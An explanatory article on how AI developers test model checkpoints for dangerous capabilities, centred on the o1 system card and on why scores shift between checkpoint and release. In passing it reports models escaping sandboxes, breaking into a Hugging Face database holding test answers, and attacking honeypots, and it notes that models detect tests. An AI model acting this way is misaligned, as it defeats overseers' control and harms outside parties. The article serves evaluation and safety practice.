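# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before they are finished: whether the results hold for the released model, and what deadline pressure does to them

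## What is a checkpoint, and why is it tested before the model is finished?

A checkpoint is a saved version of an AI model from some point in its training. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. Engineers save a checkpoint by copying the weights to storage, and can then run and test that copy while training continues. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "snapshot" for the same thing.

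Developers test checkpoints partly for safety. Before a company releases a new model, it wants to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could itself break into well-defended computer systems without human direction. A preparedness evaluation tests whether a model has, or is close to having, a capability that could cause severe harm. The name comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on such risks; other developers run the same kind of test under other names. When the developer releases the model, it also publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and their results. Many of those tests were run on a checkpoint, and users often receive a later version of the model.

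### How a model is made, and where the tests fall

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, divide model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

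Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check that the answer is correct. The model learns to follow instructions, reason at length, use tools and refuse harmful requests. It also becomes more capable. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. Two checkpoints from the same base model can therefore differ in capability as well as behaviour.

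Developers typically alternate between post-training a model and testing it until the results meet their specifications, and they can save checkpoints at any point in this process. A near-final checkpoint is saved late in post-training and is close, but not identical, to the released model. A release candidate is a version that the developer intends to release unless testing reveals a reason not to. The released model is the version users receive, with its final weights, settings and system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's own). The developer usually adds software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests.

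Preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, run while a model is still being developed. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic tested several checkpoints with safety training, several without it, and the final release candidate. It used automated tests, attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Independent organisations also test some models, usually shortly before launch.

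After the tests, the company decides which safeguards the model needs. For Opus 4.6, the Anthropic teams responsible for biology, cybersecurity and autonomous AI research summarised their findings in a report, which a separate internal team criticised. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

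The system card comes out with the model. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic distinguishes system cards from its Risk Reports, which cover all its models at once and follow their own schedule. Developers keep updating models after release. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

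### What the tests measure

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. A model can be more capable of causing harm than its predecessor but less prone to misbehave, as happened in tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was considerably better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding security flaws and writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI also planted "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Both models ran without their production safeguards, so the figures don't describe their everyday use.

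A capability score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training and scaffolding that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and work through a task in steps. In one automated test of AI research skill, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

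Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. If a tester asks a model to plan the production of a virus and the model declines, it scores zero, but the tester does not know whether it could have done the task. Developers therefore keep helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several checkpoints and on a helpful-only version.

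A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for instance, covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

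No test measures that directly. Anthropic uses proxies, including two long virology tasks on which it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It applied the corresponding protections to Opus 5 anyway, because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that already had them.

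### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound on its capability, meaning the most that anyone could get the model to do. A test gives only a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least what it did for one group of testers with one set of tools.

Let *C* be the best performance that anyone could get from a model on some set of tasks, *S* the score that the testers got, and *T* the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Leaving aside luck and faulty tests, *S* ≤ *C*, so if *S* reaches *T*, *C* does too, and the model has the dangerous capability. If *S* falls short of *T*, *C* may still reach it. To rule that out, the developer needs *g*, an upper limit on how much performance the testers failed to bring out. Then *C* ≤ *S* + *g*, so the model is below the dangerous level if *S* + *g* < *T*.

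The hard part of the calculation is finding *g*, which no single test provides. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 tasks with a standard scaffold, and the dangerous level is 60. If a better scaffold doubled its score, as one roughly did for Opus 4.6, the model would solve 70 with the same weights. Releasing it because it scored 35 would have been a mistake, even though that score was accurate.

The value of *g* may be large, because users and attackers may spend months on prompts and tools that the testers never tried. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

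Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known security flaws, but OpenAI worried that test material might have been in the training data (contamination). It built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This second result is much better evidence of capability than the perfect score.

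Developers try several ways to turn the lower bound into an upper bound. Anthropic estimated Opus 5's "capability ceiling" by reporting the highest score that any checkpoint reached on each chemical and biological test. This protects against relying on a checkpoint that happens to be weak in one subject, but it does not remove *g*, because a scaffold that limits one checkpoint's score may well limit the others' scores too.

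A developer can also reverse the burden of proof and act once it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Showing that a model is below a threshold has become harder. Anthropic's next threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had set in advance the scores below which it could rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company still concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. It relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long and complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully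 automate such a job with current or near-future scaffolding. This conclusion may well have been correct, but it was a judgment by people inside the company, and the test scores no longer supported it on their own.

### Why developers test early

Developers test a model before it is finished because several things they might do with the results are possible, or useful, only at that stage. If only the released model mattered, it would make sense to finish the model first, then test it before release.

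Safeguards take time to build, and a company that ran its first tests on the finished model would have to start building them on the planned launch day. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after preliminary tests of Astra, it could no longer rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%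 of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's policy also makes early testing necessary. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, but during development for one at the Critical level, whatever the company's plans for release. The requirement for Critical models is of little use unless someone tests them before they are finished.

Outside testers need a version to work on before launch, and the developer needs time to act on what they find. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests that leads up to the release decision. Developers have started to work more closely with outside testers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR,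 Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will work in a secure environment on site to assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring.

An early warning also lets a developer pause training, which is impossible once the model is finished. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks that summer, and held back its largest planned run for longer, until August 28. It stopped again after September 20, when a model in training used a configuration error to get around the barrier between its environment and the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, says the second stop lasted 11 days and covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

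Finally, a model can do harm before its release because the company is already using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. ITHome reports that employees at that stage can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude models write more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, which gives a faulty or hostile model a way to influence the development of its successors. California already requires the largest developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use.

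In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models without their usual guardrails when they escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the break-in was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to it.

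The incident also shows that early testing carries its own risk, since it happened during a test. A capability evaluation gives a powerful model tools and a hard target, often with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the break-in. Testing early is safer than not testing only if the test environment is secure, and securing it takes time and computing power. As of August 18, a significant number of OpenAI's training and evaluation workloads for Astra were still on hold, waiting to be moved to stricter environments. The company estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

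### A test of one version, a claim about another

Early testing has another drawback, which would remain even if every test environment were secure. The developer tests version A, then continues post-training, partly to fix what the test revealed. It releases the result as version B, and in the system card it uses the test of A to support a claim about B.

The most that B can do is *S* + *g* + *d*, where *S* is A's score, *g* is the capability that testers failed to bring out of A, and *d* is the capability the model gained between A and B. Better elicitation reduces *g* but not *d*. A developer can allow for *d* with a safety buffer, a margin between the capability level that triggers action and the level that is dangerous, meant to cover progress between tests. It can also measure the change with a paired re-test, running the same tasks on the checkpoint and the released model and comparing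 the results task by task. Otherwise it has to argue that nothing important changed. The sum doesn't work for propensities, because a tendency may grow, shrink or appear only in certain situations.

Outside readers can't always easily tell which version of a model a score describes. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that its results come from the final version unless it specifies otherwise, and also that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. Both statements can be true, and using the highest score is cautious, but readers have to notice the exception. A high score from an older checkpoint is good reason to add safeguards, but a low score is a much weaker reason to leave them out. For its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) relied on preparedness evaluations of a near-final checkpoint and released a later one.

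## Which version of o1 did its system card test?

OpenAI released o1 with a system card on December 5, 2024. It replaced o1-preview, an early version available since September. The card compared the two, and o1 did worse on several preparedness evaluations, though readers had reason to expect the finished model to do better. Two weeks later, OpenAI added a section to the card explaining that it had run those evaluations on a checkpoint and released a later version.

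OpenAI's policy at the time covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to improve itself, acquire resources or copy itself out of the company's control. OpenAI rated the risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or lower. It rated o1 Medium for persuasion and weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. It had given o1-preview the same ratings.

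### The scores in the original card

To test cybersecurity skills, OpenAI used more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges. These are exercises from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. o1 solved fewer challenges than o1-preview at all three levels of difficulty. It also scored lower on tests of programming, machine learning and laboratory knowledge:

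| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Capture the flag, collegiate level | 25% | 13% |
| Capture the flag, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (medals in machine learning competitions, 10 attempts) | 37% | about 24% |
| BioLP-Bench (troubleshooting laboratory protocols) | 36% | 33–34% |

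Some of these differences are tiny. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the gap is about two tasks. OpenAI did not say how many capture-the-flag challenges it used at each level, but if there were about 35, the professional gap would be one challenge and the collegiate gap about four. The gap on MLE-bench is larger, at roughly 10 of 75 competitions. On another test of laboratory protocols, o1 did about as well as o1-preview, and it did slightly better on open-ended questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Overall, the scores show almost none of the improvement one would expect from a new model, though they don't show that o1 was much worse than its predecessor.

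OpenAI wrote that the capture-the-flag gap was largely due to o1-preview's better instruction following. Instruction following can matter a lot in a hacking test because the model has to call its tools in a particular format. If it gets the format wrong, it can fail a challenge it could otherwise solve.

In the original card's introduction to the preparedness evaluations, OpenAI wrote that it had tested a "near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that already had its safety training. It also warned that the production model's exact scores might vary. But the tables and charts called the model "o1", and OpenAI did not say how the near-final version differed from the one it was releasing.

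The comparison with o1-preview is odder still because the o1 tested was unfinished, while the o1-preview was finished. In a note in the chapter on persuasion, OpenAI explained that the card's results for o1-preview came from the final, deployed version, not the near-final checkpoint it had evaluated before. So OpenAI had already gone back and tested a released model after first testing a checkpoint.

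### METR's test of an earlier checkpoint

The card also included a result from METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI did disclose that METR had worked with "an earlier checkpoint of o1". METR gave the model multi-step tasks in a virtual computer environment. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by having the model choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on the simple scaffold, and performed about as well as people given two hours per task.

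METR did not consider even this a good upper bound on what o1 could do. It judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it used in training. The model also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve.

If 70% of a model's failures have nothing to do with its ability, fixing the tools could raise a score of 50% to as much as 85%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since a model that gets past a tool error may still fail for another reason. METR's test still suggests that the scaffold can make more difference than a few weeks of extra training.

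### Roon's explanation

Readers noticed the low scores immediately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of the discussion in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. On the day of the release, Dylan Patel, an analyst of the chip industry, wrote that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or reduced its thinking time.

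An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Roon expected the released model to beat the checkpoint tested on MLE-bench, and was "not entirely sure" why the company had not communicated this better. In another thread, Roon wrote that the preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the actual o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

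Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon replied that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards, and that preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to showcase its abilities.

The first explanation is plausible, and press reports in 2025 later described shortened testing at OpenAI, but it doesn't make the results any more informative. The second seems backwards, or at least leaves out the hard part, because understating a model's abilities in an advertisement mostly harms the company, while understating them in a safety test may lead it to release a dangerous model.

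### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz drafted his critique before he learned about the checkpoint. In that draft he refused to believe several of the results, because o1 was clearly better than o1-preview in use. After learning why the scores were low, he rewrote the piece and made three main objections.

Mowshowitz first objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under the name of the model it was releasing, without saying that the results were out of date. This is slightly too harsh, given the sentence about a "near-final" model. But that sentence was evidently not clear enough, since Mowshowitz reads system cards closely and still lost several hours to the confusion.

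His more serious complaint was that OpenAI might not have tested the released model for dangerous capabilities at all. He could not tell who had tested it, or how long before the launch OpenAI had stopped changing it. He had the same question about o1 pro, a version released at the same time that uses more computing power to answer.

Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI had done a poor job of elicitation. The scores were so low that he would not have trusted them as a measure even of the weaker checkpoint. METR's result supports him more strongly than he realised, because he assumed that METR had tested the final o1. METR had actually tested an earlier checkpoint, and got a strong performance from it after a modest change of scaffold. This suggests that testing an old version doesn't fully explain OpenAI's weak scores, though METR and OpenAI used different tasks, which limits the comparison.

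Mowshowitz did not claim that o1 was too dangerous to release. He would not have been surprised if it deserved a Medium rating in more areas, but OpenAI's policy allowed it to release Medium models, and he would have been surprised by a High. He worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future model Medium when it should be High. On December 11 he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results described the full o1. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of December 13.

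### What OpenAI added on December 19

OpenAI names two versions of the model in the "Scope of testing" section of the revised card. It used *o1-near-final-checkpoint* for the preparedness evaluations and external red teaming, in which outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. It used *o1-dec5-release* for the multilingual tests, the tests of the model's written reasoning, and the safety evaluations, which include tests of refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), hallucinations and bias.

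A footnote gives the date of the addition. According to another, OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on December 17, and the card does not cover it. This newer version was already out when readers could first find out which versions OpenAI had tested.

The new section largely settles the labelling complaint. Mowshowitz had assumed that the refusal and jailbreak results came from an old checkpoint too. Because o1 did worse than o1-preview on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, he hoped that the real o1 had reversed the decline. According to the new section, those results did come from the real o1, but the decline may have been an error. The original card gave o1-preview a score of 0.84 and o1 a score of 0.72, but the revised card gives o1-preview 0.66, which turns the decline into an improvement.

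It is still unclear which checkpoints some of the external testers used. OpenAI attributes the external red teaming to the near-final checkpoint, but elsewhere in the card says that red teamers used various checkpoints between October and early December. METR's "earlier checkpoint" may or may not be the near-final one. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested "a version" of o1 that the card does not identify.

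The new section confirms what Mowshowitz suspected in his more serious complaint, that the published preparedness results do not come from the released model. OpenAI mentions "a final sweep before model launch" but does not say that the sweep used the launch version. The section does not address his criticism of the elicitation or mention o1 pro.

### Did the earlier results still apply?

OpenAI says it "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" to the released version of o1. It describes the changes after the near-final checkpoint as "incremental post-training improvements" to format following and instruction following, with the same base model. It gives no scores for the checkpoint and the released model on the same tests.

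Keeping the same base model rules out some large changes, such as a new round of pretraining on more data, but test scores could still change. OpenAI had blamed poor instruction following for most of the capture-the-flag gap, and instruction following is one of the two things it then improved. If OpenAI is right on both points, the released o1 would probably have scored higher than the checkpoint on those challenges.

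A higher score need not have changed the rating. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity when it solved 50%, 25% and 16% of the challenges, so the released o1 could have matched those scores and still been rated Low. The rating would be in doubt only if the released model was considerably better at hacking than o1-preview. That is possible, since Roon claimed it was better in every meaningful way, but without specifying how much better it was at hacking.

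The same reasoning is harder to apply to weapons, where o1 was already at Medium and a High rating would have blocked its release. For some of these tests OpenAI used a helpful-only model, which it called "pre-mitigation". Experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, used this version in 34 scenarios about designing new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High. The released model had the same base model and was less willing to help, so these ratings are some reassurance that it was not close to High. But OpenAI does not explain in the new section how the pre-mitigation version relates to either of the two named checkpoints.

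OpenAI's conclusion about the ratings was therefore reasonable and may well have been correct, but outsiders have to take it on trust. OpenAI had already set up the automated capture-the-flag challenges, and repeating them on the released model would have shown directly whether the improvements mattered.

### Later scores for o1

OpenAI's later system cards include o1 for comparison, but it is hard to tell from their figures how the released model did on the same tests. The cards often don't specify which version of o1 they include, and the tests changed.

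In the card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on January 31, 2025, OpenAI (2025) says that its comparison values for live models come from their latest versions. Yet all 12 of o1's scores on the tests of bias and conflicting instructions are identical to those in the December card, which suggests that OpenAI copied them. Attackers in a public jailbreaking contest did succeed less often against o1, in 1.9% of attempts compared with 5–6% in December. But the January contest covered different kinds of harm and defined success more strictly, so the lower figure does not show that o1 had become safer.

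The system card for GPT-4.5, released on February 27, 2025, has similar problems. It gives o1 a StrongReject score of 0.87, up from 0.72 in December (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4o's score rose from 0.22 to 0.37 over the same period, while o1-mini's fell from 0.83 to 0.72 by January. Because the scores moved in different directions, the test may have changed as well as the models.

The preparedness scores are also hard to compare. The GPT-4.5 card lists o1 at 11% on MLE-bench. The score reported in December was 24%, but that was with 10 attempts, and the later card does not state the number of attempts next to its figure. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had switched from all 500 tasks to a fixed set of 477. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports, describes custom scaffolds for the preparedness evaluations, so its scores also come from a different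 setup than the one used in December.

For capture the flag, the text of the GPT-4.5 card gives only GPT-4.5's scores, which were 53%, 16% and 2% at the three levels. The first two are higher than o1's scores in December, although OpenAI writes that GPT-4.5 performs below o1 on most preparedness evaluations. Perhaps the released o1 was better at these challenges than the checkpoint, or perhaps capture the flag was an exception, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

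After o1, OpenAI changed which versions it tested. The o3-mini system card included a scope section from the start, and OpenAI ran every test on the launched model except the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human raters. For GPT-4.5, it ran automated preparedness evaluations on early checkpoints and repeated them on the launched model.

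## What can change a test result between a checkpoint and the release?

If OpenAI had published scores for both versions of o1 on the same hacking challenges, readers would have known how much the scores differed, but not why. The released model might have become better at hacking, or only learned to call its tools in the right format. It might also have had more time to think, or the difference might have been due to chance. The reason determines whether the test of the checkpoint was out of date or misleading from the start.

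### Four parts of a difference

Suppose a developer runs the same tasks on a checkpoint, version A, and on the released model, version B. The difference between their scores is the sum of four terms:

*S*(B) − *S*(A) = *d* + *e* + *s* + *n*

As before, *d* is the change in ability, and *e* is the change in how much of that ability the test elicits. If A lost five points to badly formatted answers and B loses none, *e* is five points. The term *s* covers changes in the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, the limit on thinking time and any filters. The last term, *n*, is measurement noise; either version would score slightly differently if the developer reran the test.

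If the score rose because of *d*, the developer's result for A was correct but is now out of date. An increase due to *e* is more serious, because A could already do more than its score suggested.

The terms can overlap. Extra thinking time may help B more than A if B has learned to use it well. The developer could count the additional gain under either *d* or *s* without changing the total.

| What changes | Main term | Usual effect on the score |
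|---|---|---|
| Further reinforcement learning | Ability | Up on tasks like those in training, uncertain on others |
| Better instruction and format following | Elicitation | Up |
| Tool-use training | Elicitation and ability | Up, if the test uses similar tools |
| Refusal training | Elicitation | Down |
| Larger thinking budget | System | Up |
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | System | Slightly down, or none |
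| New system prompt | System | Either way |
| Safeguards outside the model | System | Down |
| Better elicitation by the testers | Elicitation | Up |
| Variation between runs and nearby checkpoints | Noise | Either way |

### More training

Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely, so more of it usually raises scores on tasks that resemble the training tasks. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on making such training more efficient, reports gains of about three and six points in roughly a hundred training steps for two models. With the baseline method, a model with 14 billion parameters (weights) went from 24.7% at step 220 to a peak of 27.4% at step 300, and one with 32 billion went from 36.8% at step 290 to 42.6% at step 410. Large companies may train more gently near the end, but if reinforcement learning continues after the test, the released model could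 be noticeably more capable than the tested checkpoint.

Scores can also fall. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book about training models on a small budget, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on managing reinforcement learning runs, concludes that the most recent checkpoint is not necessarily the one to keep.

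How much a score rises also depends on how many attempts the model gets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores before and after extra training, using the 30 competition maths problems in AIME'24. For one model, DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 9 points with a single attempt, but by only 0.2 points with ten. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. This pattern isn't general, since S1.1-7B, which learned from worked examples instead, gained 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. The number of attempts matters for preparedness evaluations because a hacker can often try many times. A test with 12 attempts per challenge, like the one OpenAI used for o1, may barely show a gain in reliability that would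 be obvious with one attempt.

Better instruction following can raise scores outside hacking tests too. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied almost 30 combinations of models and training methods on 12 public benchmarks. Training a base model to reason raised its scores in mathematics and logic considerably. They attributed much of the improvement across benchmarks to better instruction following. Gains of that kind belong mostly in *e* rather than *d*.

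Training can also make a model worse at following the required answer format. In the same study, models trained narrowly on programming got many questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, some models gave the number instead of the letter. Others put the answer inside Python code, where the scoring software could miss it. If a developer tests a checkpoint with this problem and later fixes it, the score will jump without the model learning anything about the subject.

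Tool-use training has a larger effect on long tasks, because small errors add up. If a task takes 50 tool calls and a single malformed call ruins it, a model that gets 98% of its calls right will finish without an error 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). Raising its accuracy to 99.5% per call would increase that to 78%. Real models can often recover from a bad call, so the actual effect is smaller, but a small improvement per call can still change the final score a lot. Some of the improvement is a gain in ability, because the model may also learn when to use a tool and what to do with the output. The improvement may not appear in an outside tester's scaffold if its tools work differently from those used in training.

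Refusal training lowers scores without removing much ability. Suppose a checkpoint refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 80. After more refusal training, it refuses 60 and solves 15 of the other 40. Its score falls from 30% to 15%, but it still solves 37.5% of the tasks it attempts. Someone who finds a way around the refusals gets the old performance back. Testing a helpful-only model avoids this problem, but that model is a separate version with its own training. If the developer makes it from an early checkpoint and then continues reinforcement learning on the main model, the helpful-only score won't reflect what the main model learns afterwards.

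### A score that looks safely low

A modest change in formatting can overturn a result, as an invented example shows. A checkpoint solves 52 of 200 hacking tasks, or 26%, and the developer's threshold is 35%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of tasks, is the square root of 0.26 × 0.74 / 200, or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 20% to 32%. The whole interval is under 35%, so the model seems to fall below the threshold.

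The checkpoint failed 148 tasks. In 44 of them it made a formatting error, such as misspelling the name of a tool or leaving out the brackets around the flag. The developer then trains the model further to make the product easier to use, which turns 22 of these failures into successes. Only 18 were needed to reach the threshold, so the released model, which solves 74 tasks (37%), is above it.

The developer calculated the confidence interval correctly, but the interval describes one checkpoint with one set-up and doesn't account for the model later ceasing to make formatting errors. The developer could have learned more by reading the failures. If all 44 had become successes, the score would have been 48%, so the checkpoint's results already showed that the model might be above the threshold. In real tests, spurious failures can make up a much larger share, as METR judged they did for o1.

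Testers can work around these errors without waiting for training to fix them. They can write software that accepts a slightly wrong format, or tell the model what it got wrong and let it try again. They also get better at elicitation with practice, and can return to an old method if a new one does worse. Leaving noise aside, their best score for a given model can therefore rise but not fall.

If the testers improve their scaffold after testing the checkpoint, part of the released model's higher score comes from the new scaffold. To separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, they have to run the new scaffold on the old checkpoint as well. Zhang and colleagues describe the same approach in research on systems that improve their own software. For one such system, researchers hold the model fixed and compare the old and new software around it.

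### The same weights with different settings

A developer can change a model's score without further training, for example by changing the thinking budget, which limits how much the model can write while working out an answer. A model that runs out of room may never reach the answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores fell when they lowered the limit on output length. Bengio and colleagues report that extra computing power at the time of use has produced particularly large gains on more complex reasoning tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. If a developer tests a checkpoint and then sells a version with a larger thinking budget, the test may understate what customers can do with the released model.

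Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. The rounding errors often matter little, and when they do matter, they usually make the model worse. They can have odd effects in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network, the "experts", for each piece of text. Verma describes a case in which quantization changed which experts a model used. It is generally more cautious to test the full-precision model and release a quantized one, because tests on a quantized model could miss some ability that the full-precision model has.

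Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the effect of several other settings on nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts the choice to the more likely words, moved them by up to 8. Scores were highest when the prompt used instructions written for mathematics and the chat format used in training, and they fell without that format.

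The computers and software used for testing can also change a score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, one model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points. They also compared testing software on two models. The choice had no effect on one, but the other, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect on a large commercial model, because the models tested were small and each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points. Still, if developers test a checkpoint on a research cluster and the released model on the servers that customers use, some of the difference they find may have nothing to do with training.

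The product around a model adds more settings. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests changes to a programmer's code. Software in the code editor controls when to call the model, how to display its suggestions and whether to keep those the programmer ignored. These choices can change test results even when the checkpoint stays the same, so GitHub treats a checkpoint and its software settings as a single unit in its experiments. A system prompt can also change results. For example, an instruction to keep answers short could hurt a model's performance on a long task, while a clear description of its tools could improve it.

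Filters and other safeguards outside the model lower its test scores without changing its abilities. If the developer tests the checkpoint without filters and the released model with them, the score drops and the model wrongly seems to have become less capable. The developer needs scores both with and without filters, because ordinary users face the filters but someone who steals the weights does not.

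### Noise between runs and between checkpoints

The same checkpoint can score differently each time it is tested, because language models normally generate text partly at random. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices. They recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

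Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Another set of questions, written just as carefully, might happen to suit the model better or worse. For a test with *N* questions and *K* attempts at each, with scores averaged over the attempts, the two combine as follows:

standard error² = (data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*

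More questions reduce both kinds of noise, while more attempts reduce only prediction noise. In the invented example, *N* is 200, *K* is 1 and the standard error is 3.1 points. If data and prediction variance are equal, giving the model ten attempts at each of the 200 tasks lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. Giving it one attempt at each of 2,000 tasks takes the same number of runs and lowers the standard error to 1.0. The second option is much more precise, but it requires writing 1,800 more hacking tasks.

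Scores also differ between neighbouring checkpoints, even near the end of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, covered a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. They studied pretraining, so the variation in post-training may be larger or smaller. Wang warns that a small number of training steps can add more noise than signal.

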